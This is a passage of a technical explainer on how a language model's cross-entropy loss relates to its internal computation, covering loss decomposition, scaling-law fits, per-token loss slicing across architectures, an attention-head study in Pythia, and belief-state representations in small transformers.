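# What a language model's cross-entropy loss says about its internal computation

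## Cross-entropy loss, internal computation and the questions that connect them

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. The training procedure does not specify how the network should arrive at its predictions.

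Researchers can read off the loss at any point in training, but the computation inside the network is much harder to study. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies it, is slow work, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists researcher time, experimental complexity and computing power among its demands. It would therefore be useful if the loss carried information about the computation. It does to a limited extent, which depends on what one means by "loss" and "computation".

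### Loss as a floor plus a divergence

Suppose a model predicts each token of a three-token text from the tokens before it, and gives the tokens that actually occurred probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, the three losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and their average, 1.07 nats per token, is the cross-entropy loss. With logarithms to base 2, they are 1, 3.32 and 0.32 bits, and the average is 1.55 bits per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that gave all three tokens a probability of about 0.34 would have the same cross-entropy loss, even though it predicted the second token better and the other two worse.

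Over a long text the average settles near an expected value, and this value splits into two parts. Write p for the text distribution, that is, the true probability of each next token in each context, and q for the model's distribution. Since −log q = −log p + log(p/q), averaging over contexts and next tokens gives

L(q) = average of H(p) + average of KL(p‖q).

The first term is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for a predictor who knows p exactly. It does not depend on the model and is the loss floor, E. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text distribution to the model, the average extra loss from predicting with q when the true distribution is p. Suppose two tokens can follow a context, with true probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives each 0.5. The entropy is 0.611 nats, the divergence is 0.082, and the loss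 in that context is 0.693. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. A model's loss minus the floor is its excess loss.

For a calibrated model, the excess loss also equals the information about the next token that the context contains but the model's prediction leaves out, as *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows in a short derivation. A model is calibrated if, across all the occasions on which it makes a given prediction, the next tokens occur at the predicted rates. A calibrated model can still predict poorly. For example, a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall token frequencies is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is far above the floor. Real models seem to be close to calibrated. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections to the predictions of 45 publicly available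 models, the loss fell by less than 0.34%, though this kind of test can only give a lower bound on the miscalibration.

### Comparing losses, and the fall towards a constant

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a sentence is 24 nats, its loss per token is 4 nats with a tokenizer that splits the sentence into six tokens and 3 nats with one that splits it into eight, even though the model predicts the whole sentence equally well. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token for English text. At the three to four characters per token that the paper assumes, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Claude Shannon's estimate of about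 1 bit from experiments in which people guessed the next letter.

Some text is easier to predict than other text, so a model's loss varies between texts even when it is measured per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss of one model, Qwen2.5-72B, at 0.479 nats per byte on web pages collected in 2019 and 0.395 on pages collected in August 2026, well after the model's release. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that a much smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, has a markedly higher loss on poems than on web text or Wikipedia. Loss can therefore be used to compare two models only if both have predicted the same text.

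On a fixed text, loss falls with scale in a regular way. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models on images, video, mathematics problems and paired text and images, and found that in nearly every case a constant plus a power law, L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α, described the loss well, with x the number of parameters or the amount of computing. They took the constant for the entropy of the data and the falling term for the KL divergence. That reading assumes that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would match the data distribution exactly. For language, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla study, trained over 400 models of 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and its formula for the loss with N parameters and D training tokens has become the standard one:

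L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication, puts α at about 0.35. At that value, doubling the number of parameters reduces the middle term by a little over a fifth and leaves the other two unchanged. However, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) cites evidence that at very large scales the loss falls more slowly than the formula predicts.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives a power law for how loss depends on the amount of training data from two measurable properties of text. First, the correlation between tokens n places apart weakens roughly as n^(−β), where β is unrelated to the one above. Second, the entropy of the next token, given n preceding tokens, approaches its limit as n^(−γ). With P training tokens, sampling noise hides any correlation smaller than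 about P^(−1/2), so a model can only learn to use context up to a distance that grows as P^(1/(2β)). The excess loss should therefore fall as P^(−γ/(2β)), and small models trained from scratch on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles followed this prediction closely. The derivation connects the loss to how far back the model uses the text, but only if the model learns to use the context within that distance fast enough for the remaining errors there to be negligible.

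It is tempting to take the constant E from such a fit and call it the floor, but the constant turns out to be fragile. The replication found that the published Chinchilla value differed significantly from its own. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage* goes further:

 the paper, whose full title is *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), fits the same formula to two different selections of training runs on one web corpus, and gets a constant of 0.41 from one and 1.13 from the other. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, explain how this can happen. Very different settings of the formula's parameters can fit the observed losses almost equally well and part company only beyond them. In an artificial example of theirs, two fits within 1% of the best attainable fitting error disagreed by a factor of 75 about the computing needed to reach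 a given loss. Nor can one leave the constant out, since for the Pythia family of open models *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that doing so changes the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

A firmer constraint is that the loss on natural text cannot be split exactly into the entropy floor and the model's excess above it. Any model's expected loss is an upper bound on the floor. Scheibner and colleagues found that on web text this bound keeps falling as the model sees more context, out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put the floor for recent English web text between 0.26 and 0.33 nats per byte, where the upper end is the lowest loss reached by any model they tested. On these figures, that model's excess could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a fifth of its total loss. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex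 Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a word does not by itself reveal how much of it is entropy and how much is excess. In toy tasks, researchers can compute the floor exactly because they write the process that generates the data, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from such tasks.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation as a series of additions. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head computes weights for the current and earlier positions, transforms the vectors at those positions, and adds their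 weighted sum to the current vector. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (each of these is a neuron), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. The vector at each position, to which all these components add, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, another matrix converts it into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

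### Four meanings of internal computation

The phrase "internal computation" covers at least four things in a language model. The most superficial is the input-output function, which maps each context to a distribution over next tokens. This function is hardly internal, but every inference from loss has to go through it, because the loss depends only on the function and the text. The next is the network's representations, the vectors of activations it computes for a given input at a given layer.

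The algorithm consists of the steps by which the components jointly produce a prediction. Interpretability researchers call this a mechanism and describe it as a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, or features in the activations, and whose edges are the flows of information between them. In one well-known example, two attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Where the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, they raise the probability of "B".

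Researchers usually get evidence for a circuit from ablation. They remove a component's output, or replace it with its average or with its output on another input, and observe how the predictions change. If ablating a head ruins predictions on repeated patterns but doesn't affect other predictions, the head is probably part of the circuit for repetition. A small rise in loss is weaker evidence that a component did little in the intact network, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, which is called the hydra effect.

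Last come the weights themselves. They determine the mechanism and the representations, and through these the function. A short argument shows that loss can never determine the weights in return. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, an MLP with m neurons computes

MLP(x) = g(x·a₁)b₁ + g(x·a₂)b₂ + … + g(x·aₘ)bₘ,

where g is the nonlinear function, aᵤ holds the weights by which neuron u reads from the residual stream, and bᵤ the weights by which it writes back. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Exchange neurons 1 and 2, moving both their reading and their writing weights, and the two matrices change while the output stays the same for every possible input. The loss therefore stays the same on every possible text, including at the floor. An MLP with 4,096 distinct neurons has 4,096! such arrangements, a number of about 13,000 digits.

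A reordered network is the same network with its parts relabelled, so it matters little that loss cannot determine the order. Representations can also change without affecting the loss. Ferrando and colleagues consider a network that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. One can rotate the vectors after the first matrix and undo the rotation in the second without changing the output. The nonlinear function in an MLP prevents this for its neurons, but an attention head contains pairs of matrices that enter the computation only as a product, so the rotation is possible there. Loss therefore cannot determine the coordinates in which a network represents something. These examples don't show whether it determines anything less arbitrary about the representations or the algorithm.

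### Four questions

We can state what remains open about the function, the representations and the mechanism as four questions, with p, q and E defined as above.

1. Suppose L(q) = E, the lowest possible loss. By the decomposition, q then equals p in every context that occurs in the text, so the function is settled there, and contexts that never occur remain unconstrained. What must hold of the representations and the mechanism that produce such a function? One proposal is that the activations must encode belief states, the probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden states of the process generating the text.

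2. Suppose L(q) = E + ε, with ε small but above zero. The average divergence is then exactly ε. Do conclusions that hold at the floor still hold approximately near it, and if so, how small must ε be?

3. Suppose two models q₁ and q₂ predict the same text with the same tokenizer, and L(q₁) − L(q₂) = δ. The floor cancels, so δ is exactly the difference between their average divergences, and a researcher can estimate it without knowing E. Does a positive δ imply that the second model has some mechanism that the first lacks? And if the models are loss-matched, meaning that δ is no larger than the variation between repeated runs of one training setup, do they share their mechanisms?

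4. Suppose a researcher has identified a mechanism in a network and knows what it computes. How much does the loss rise when an ablation removes it, and how much did the loss fall when training formed it? One theory holds that networks acquire discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, its "quanta", one by one, and that the smooth decline of the loss is the sum of many such small drops.

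## What a loss difference says about particular predictions

The difference δ between two models' losses on a text is the average, over its tokens, of the first model's loss minus the second's. This gap can be positive on some tokens and negative on others, and many different patterns of gaps have the same average. A δ of 0.002 nats could come from a tiny advantage on every token, a large advantage on very few tokens, or large advantages and disadvantages that almost cancel.

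### Frequency times gain

Suppose a mechanism affects the prediction of a fraction p of the tokens in a text and lowers the loss on those tokens by g nats on average. Over N tokens it saves pN × g nats in total, and dividing by N gives

fall in average loss = p × g.

An ability that matters for one token in a thousand, and reduces the loss on each of those tokens by 2 nats, lowers the average loss by only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats, say from 2.700 to 2.698. Yet a 2-nat reduction multiplies the probability of the correct token by e², or about 7.4, for example from 0.1 to 0.74. Raising the probability of every correct token by a factor of 1.002 would lower the average loss by about the same amount. A rare ability can therefore barely change the average loss even if it greatly changes the predictions that depend on it. If the mechanism behind the ability makes some other predictions worse, the reduction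 in average loss shrinks by the frequency of those predictions times the average increase in their loss.

Suppose a second model's average loss is δ nats per token lower than the first's. If the second model is no worse than the first on any token, it can be better by g nats or more on at most a fraction δ/g of tokens. With δ = 0.002, at most one token in a thousand can improve by 2 nats or more. If the second model is worse on some tokens, δ alone doesn't set this limit, because increases in loss on those tokens can offset gains on others.

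### How far low loss forces agreement

Even on a single context, two models can have the same expected loss but make very different predictions. Suppose that two tokens can follow the context and are equally likely. One model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each model's loss is 0.105 nats when the token it gave 0.9 occurs and 2.303 nats when the other does, so both have an expected loss of 1.204 nats. The lowest possible expected loss is 0.693 nats, so each model has an excess loss of 0.511 nats.

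Models that far above the floor have room to err in opposite directions. Closer to the floor they have less, because each must be close to the true distribution p, and so they must be close to each other. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this precise. It uses the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each token. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible token. In the example it is 0.8. The inequality states that in any context

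TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2).

Now let two models, q₁ and q₂, each have an excess loss of at most e, so that the average KL divergence from p is at most e for both. The average of a set of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the average distance between p and q₁ is at most √(e/2), and the same holds for q₂. The distance from q₁ to q₂ cannot exceed the distance from q₁ to p plus the distance from p to q₂. Hence

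average TV(q₁, q₂) ≤ 2√(e/2) = √(2e).

When e = 0.02, the bound is 0.2. This is nearly the best possible bound, because two models can each have an excess loss of 0.0204 and lie exactly 0.2 apart. This happens when two tokens are equally likely and one model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. When e = 0.5, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no two distributions can be further apart than that. Because the bound is proportional to the square root of e, halving it requires reducing both models' excess loss to a quarter.

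Even a useful bound applies only to the average over contexts. Two models that each have an excess loss of 0.02 nats could both match the text's distribution perfectly in 96% of contexts and still disagree sharply in the other 4%. In those contexts, two continuations might be equally likely, with one model giving them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other giving them 0.1 and 0.9. Each model's excess loss there would be 0.511 nats, which adds only about 0.02 to the average (0.04 × 0.511). If the contexts that interest a researcher are rare, the bound hardly constrains what the models do in them.

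For natural text, e is also unknown. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the best model they tested has an excess between almost 0 and 0.07 nats per byte. At four bytes per token, the upper end is 0.28 nats per token, so the bound for two models of that quality could be anywhere from nearly 0 to 0.75. Knowing δ doesn't help, because two models with identical losses may both be close to the floor or both far above it.

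### Slicing the loss by kind of token

Researchers can recover some of the detail lost in averaging by grouping the tokens of a text by some property and comparing the models' losses within each group. A group that makes up a fraction p of the tokens and has an average gap of g contributes p × g to the overall difference δ, so its share is p × g/δ.

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, used this method to find out why a family of more efficient architectures still performed worse than the transformer. These models replace attention with gated convolutions. A convolution adds up earlier positions with weights that depend only on how far back each one is, whereas attention computes its weights from the content of the tokens. Gating multiplies the convolution's result, number by number, by another transformation of the input. The team trained 17 models of 70 million to 1.4 billion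 parameters with the same infrastructure on the Pile, a large public text collection, and looked at where the losses differed.

Their slice isolates associative recall, the ability to reuse a pairing that appeared earlier in the same text. If an article has mentioned Tim Rice, a model that reads "Tim" again can recall the surname. Nobody knows which tokens in raw text require recall, so the team used a simple rule. A token counts as a recall hit if it completes a bigram (a pair of consecutive tokens) that has already occurred in the context and occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. The second condition excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model could have memorised. Hits made up 6.4% of the tokens. At about 360 million parameters, the losses in nats per token were as follows.

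| Model | All tokens | Recall hits | Other tokens | Reported share of gap due to hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 | – |
| H3 (gated convolution) | 2.34 | 1.57 | 2.40 | 65.8% |
| Hyena (gated convolution) | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 | 98.2% |
| RWKV (gated convolution) | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 | 100% |
| Convolution without gating | 2.57 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 40.5% |

Multiplying frequency by gain shows how much of a model's overall gap comes from recall hits. H3 is 0.88 nats worse than attention on these tokens, which contributes 0.064 × 0.88 = 0.056 nats, or about 60% of its overall gap of 0.09. For RWKV the product is 0.042, more than its whole gap of 0.03, because RWKV was slightly better than attention on the other tokens. The reported share is capped at 100%, which hides this compensation. Arora and colleagues put the average share for the gated-convolution models at 82%.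 That figure is approximate, since the losses in the table imply about 70% for Hyena rather than 98%, but most of the gap clearly comes from a small minority of tokens. The gap was widest for the bigrams that were rarest in training. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a lower loss on the hits than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

The rule counts only exact repetitions, so this slice leaves out some recall, such as when a model recalls a synonym or predicts "cheaper" because the text has been discussing a budget.

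This result was unexpected because gated convolutions had passed earlier synthetic tests of recall. Those tests required recalling one association per sequence, but ordinary text can require many. When Arora and colleagues built a synthetic task with many queries per sequence, two-layer attention models solved it with vectors of 64 numbers at every length up to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens.

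The team then added three layers to a convolutional model with about 360 million parameters, with attention operating only at tokens that had occurred before. This closed 85% of the gap on recall hits, while attention at randomly chosen tokens closed none of it. In a smaller model, attention at random tokens closed about a third of the gap, but attention at repeated tokens closed far more.

### Recurrent and hybrid models since 2023

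*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) repeated the slicing on several recurrent models, which compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. These included Mamba and a new model, JRT-RNN, that processes the first part of a text as a whole rather than from left to right. JRT-RNN predicted recall hits with rare bigrams better than the other models did, and its advantage grew with the distance between the two occurrences. It was worse on rare bigrams that had not occurred in the context. The paper attributes this to JRT-RNN's training, which computed a loss on only 65% as many tokens.

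In the same work, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters matched a transformer with 1.3 billion in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) but scored 5 points lower on average on tasks that require finding information in a document. Repeating the document and question in the prompt raised Mamba's average from 42.8 to 52.6, above the transformer's 47.8 without repetition. The transformer's average also rose with repetition.

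By 2026 many developers were building hybrids, which have both attention and recurrent layers. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, with Olmo Hybrid 7B, which has a closely matched tokenizer, data mixture and training recipe. It measured the difference in loss at every token of prose, Python, HTML and LaTeX texts. The hybrid had lower loss on most kinds of token, but by different amounts. In prose its advantage averaged 0.0384 nats on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.0238 on function words, such as prepositions and articles. A gap of 0.04 nats means that the hybrid gave the correct token a probability about 4% higher. The difference between content and function words remained after a regression controlled for word frequency, difficulty, position and repetition.

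The contrast may arise partly because some predictions have less room to improve. Li and Merrill prove that if a predictor already knows that the next token belongs to a class of n tokens, no further information about the context can lower its expected loss by more than the logarithm of n. This limit is 0.69 nats for a choice between two brackets and 9.2 nats for a choice among 10,000 nouns, so the maximum possible g is lower for small classes.

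The hybrid's advantage shrank towards zero on tokens that completed a long sequence already present in the context, so recall accounted for little of the gap between these two models. We would expect this if the hybrid's attention layers supply the recall that gated convolutions lacked. The hybrid also gained less on closing brackets than on opening ones. In controlled tests with the relevant cue 32 to 1,024 tokens before the prediction, the hybrid did better at identifying which of two people had a given role or attribute, while the transformer did better at closing an open bracket or tag. All these tests require information from earlier in the text, so distance alone does not explain the difference.

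Li and Merrill also broke down the losses of three 1-billion-parameter models by type of token, at intervals during training. By the later checkpoints, a transformer and a recurrent model without attention had roughly equal average losses. However, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, and lower on content words that did not continue a repetition. Such differences can easily cancel in the average, where each is weighted by how often its tokens occur. If a tenth of all tokens completed repeated sequences, a deficit of 0.15 nats on them would raise the average loss by 0.015 nats, and an advantage of 0.017 nats on the remaining tokens would offset that.

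### From a slice to a circuit

Comparing two models' losses on a slice of the text shows where the models behave differently, but not which components cause the difference. Like the overall loss, the loss on a slice depends only on the model's input-output function and the text, so two networks that compute the same function with different circuits have the same loss on every slice.

The slice labels also do not identify the computation behind a prediction. A transformer could achieve a low loss on recall hits through induction heads, which are attention heads that look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. But it could predict some of these tokens equally well by tracking the topic, which makes certain words likely without any lookup. Li and Merrill acknowledge that their labels are noisy in this way, since a noun may be almost a copy in one sentence and depend on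 the state of the story in another. They describe their analysis of natural text as correlational and do not attribute the hybrid's advantage to particular layers or heads.

The same behavioural gap can also have more than one explanation. *Zoology* attributed the recall gap to whether a model can mix tokens according to their content, and supported this by adding attention to a convolutional model. That experiment is stronger evidence than slicing because it changed the network. It showed that attention at repeated tokens is enough to close most of the gap, but other mechanisms might also be enough. *When Does Content-Based Routing Work?* (2026) argues that comparing attention with recurrence conflates two ingredients: a separate representation of each token that reflects the context on both sides, and a direct comparison of pairs of tokens. In its experiments on selecting tokens by content,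 recurrent models that read only forwards reached at most 2%, but those that read in both directions reached 99.5% once they had pairwise comparison, so recurrence itself was not the obstacle in that task.

To choose between explanations of a trained model, researchers have to intervene in its computation. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports such an intervention on hybrid models, which store information about earlier text both in vectors that their attention layers use and in the state of their recurrent layers. The experimenters let a model read a context, reset one of these stores while keeping the other, and then had the model continue with a question. They conclude that the model cannot retrieve particular items from the recurrent state. This attributes retrieval to the attention store, but that store spans many layers and heads, so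 the finding is much less specific than identifying a circuit.

### A skill that worsened while the loss fell

A model's loss can also fall steadily while its performance on a particular task gets worse. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked such a decline during the training of Pythia-160M, a small open model with many saved checkpoints, and then looked for the components responsible. Their task asks the model to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Accuracy is the fraction of prompts on which the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

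On a fixed sample of the Pile, the model's loss fell from 3.734 nats at step 1,000 to 3.140 at step 2,000, 2.964 at step 3,000, 2.801 at step 5,000 and 2.677 at step 10,000. Accuracy on the names began near chance, dropped to 0.317 at step 2,000 and later rose almost to its maximum. The drop also occurred in nine further training runs with different random seeds, data orders or initial weights, where the lowest accuracy was between 0.147 and 0.363.

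The two curves are consistent. At the model's low point, dividing the two names' probability equally between them would have lowered the loss on such a choice by about 0.4 nats. If one token in a thousand required a choice like this, which is probably far too many, and the model's wrong preference added about 0.4 nats to the loss each time, the average loss would be 0.0004 nats higher. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000 the loss fell by 0.594 nats, more than a thousand times as much.

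The loss on the name prompts may not have risen either. Loss depends on the probability of the right name, so it can improve while accuracy, which depends on which of the two names is more probable, gets worse. This would happen if the right name's probability rose from 0.005 to 0.012 while the repeated name's rose from 0.004 to 0.024. Both names were unlikely at the low point, with average probabilities of 0.0238 for the repeated name and 0.0118 for the right one, and on 98.67% of prompts the model's most probable next token was neither of them.

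Dahiya and Blondin needed interventions to explain the drop. They used separate prompts to select attention heads that appeared to worsen the prediction at the low point, then replaced each head's output at the last token with its average output on sentences without a repeated name. This moved the model's preference towards the right name. When they changed only the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution followed the new name, which is good evidence that these heads copy names. They also identified the head that does most to favour the right name in the fully trained model, where it lowers the repeated name's score. This head directed less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name at step 2,000, and 85% at step 3,000.

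When the researchers transplanted the mature head's weights into the model at its low point, accuracy rose from 0.317 to 0.687. The average gap between the two names' logits moved 35% of the way to its value at the end of training. It moved 68% of the way in the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 41% in the one with 1 billion. The change in this head therefore accounts for a substantial part of the recovery, and other components must account for the rest. The study found a similar dip on a factual-recall task, where accuracy fell from 0.567 to 0.083 before recovering to 0.917, but no such reversal for subject-verb agreement. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops before suppression. Suppressing a repeated name may help little until the model has begun to copy it, or the order may depend on the training data.

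## What low loss requires a network to represent

If two contexts have different next-token distributions but produce the same activations, the network makes the same prediction in both, and its loss is higher than it needs to be. A network with low loss must therefore produce different activations for contexts when treating them alike would raise its loss substantially.

### The cost of a lost distinction

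Let X be the context, Y the next token and Z the final representation, the vector from which the last matrix computes the logits. Z is a function of X, and the model predicts from Z alone. No predictor that uses only Z can have an expected loss below H(Y|Z), the entropy of the next token given Z. A predictor that uses the whole context can reach H(Y|X), the loss floor. Hence

excess loss ≥ H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(Y;X|Z).

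The last term is the conditional mutual information, that is, the information about the next token that the context contains and Z lacks. The derivation is standard information theory. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, credits it to a textbook and gives an equivalent form, the average KL divergence from the best prediction given X to the best prediction given Z. Any further excess arises because the model does not make the best use of Z:

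excess loss = I(Y;X|Z) + average of KL(p(Y|Z)‖q).

Suppose two situations are equally common and together make up 1% of the positions in a text. Two tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in one situation and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. If the network's representation Z is the same in both, the best prediction gives each token a probability of 0.5, and the expected loss at these positions is 0.693 nats. A model that separates the situations can reach 0.325. Merging them therefore adds 0.368 nats at each of these positions, or 0.01 × 0.368 ≈ 0.0037 nats per token averaged over the text. A model with a smaller excess loss than this cannot have merged them. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 in one situation and the reverse in the other, merging would add only about 0.0002 nats per token.

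The losses from separate mergers add up, and their total cannot exceed the excess loss. This limit is tight when the loss is near the floor. But an excess of 0.28 nats per token, the upper estimate for the best model that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, would allow mergers like the first one at three quarters of all positions.

Sevetlidis compares cross-entropy with classification accuracy, which is less demanding because it depends only on which answer is most probable. If the same answer has a 51% chance of being correct for one input and a 99% chance for another, a classifier can treat the two inputs alike without losing accuracy. Under cross-entropy, treating equal numbers of such inputs alike raises the average loss by 0.188 nats per input.

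The inequality is a weak constraint because it counts information even when no part of the network can use it. Activations are long lists of real numbers, and even an untrained network will usually give different contexts slightly different activations, so I(Y;X|Z) can be zero even when the predictions are terrible. In a network with low loss, the differences in Z must also be large enough to change the logits. The inequality also sets only a minimum, since Z may contain any amount of information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

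### Belief states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates a sequence by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token at each move. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows the HMM but sees only the tokens, assigns to its hidden states.

Consider an HMM that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats the cycle. It has three hidden states, S0, S1 and SR, one for each step. Before the first token, the observer gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. It cannot have come from S0, and it is twice as likely to have come from S1, which always emits 1, as from SR, which does so half the time. The process then moves one step on, so the new belief state is 2/3 for SR and 1/3 for S0. If the second token is also 1, it must have been the random bit, and the observer is certain that the process is back at S0. In general,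 let the row vector η hold the current belief state, and let the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ hold the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state. On seeing x, the observer updates η to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the probability of x.

Different belief states can give the same prediction for the next token. After 01, the observer is certain that the random bit comes next. After 10, the process is equally likely to be in S0 or S1. In both cases the next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the final representation can be the same for both histories without increasing the loss. But if the next token is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

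A recurrent network that merged these histories would have higher loss one step later, because its state is all it keeps of the past. To reach the lowest possible loss, it must retain everything about the past that helps predict any future token. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens through attention, so the argument does not carry over directly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues acknowledge this gap in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), and conjecture that an optimal transformer must still have the full belief state at each position, either in a single layer or spread across several.

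### A predicted fractal

The first test of the idea used an HMM called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, one for each state. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token of the state it has reached with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. A belief state here is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The points for all possible token sequences form a fractal.

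Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional vectors to predict the next token of this process. They then used linear regression to map the final residual stream to the belief state. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal closely. The error was similar when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

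Mess3 is nevertheless a weak test of whether networks represent more than their next prediction. In this process, the probability of each next token is 0.659 times the belief in the corresponding state, plus 0.114. An invertible linear map therefore turns beliefs into predictions, so the output of any model that predicts Mess3 well must implicitly contain the belief state.

Their other process emits two random bits and then their exclusive or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, before starting again. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. No single layer's activations were enough to recover the belief states well, but the activations of all the layers together were. Distances between belief states in this combined representation closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95) and matched differences in next-token predictions much less closely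 (R² = 0.31). The network thus kept distinctions that did not affect its prediction of the next token. These distinctions had faded by the final layer, where losing them does not raise the loss.

A network can reach the lowest possible loss without representing belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly but has no linear representation of the belief states. The linear form seems to result from training.

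### Beliefs about several things at once

A text can depend on many hidden variables, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent three-state processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432. A network could track the joint probabilities of all combinations of hidden states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. Because the processes are independent, both representations permit the lowest possible loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one a network uses.

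The trained transformers represented each process in its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly at right angles to the others. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. Larger models did the same, even though they had ample room for the joint representation.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who doesn't know which tokens were replaced will have correlated beliefs about the five processes, so tracking the processes separately loses information. Even so, within a few hundred training steps the networks compressed their activations to about ten dimensions. With more noise they later expanded into further dimensions, but with 20% of tokens randomised they stayed close to the factored form. Part of a model's excess loss can therefore come from treating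 related things as independent.

Beliefs about processes that influence each other can also be separable. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers on two simulated agents, each of which received the other's output as its input. Linear maps from the activations recovered the belief state about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. The team then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one agent with the belief from a different token sequence. The KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those an ideal observer would make from the new belief was about 98% lower than if the edit had had no effect. With some other processes, such edits did not reliably steer the predictions.

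So far, the training data always rewarded the networks for using the beliefs in question. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, removed part of that reward. Their data is made up of groups of three tokens in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. Each token has a positive or a negative variant, and each effect matches the cause with probability p. One effect adds log(p/(1−p)) to the log-odds of the matching variant of the cause, two that agree add twice that, and two that disagree cancel. With p = 0.8, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 and two agreeing effects give 16 to 1.

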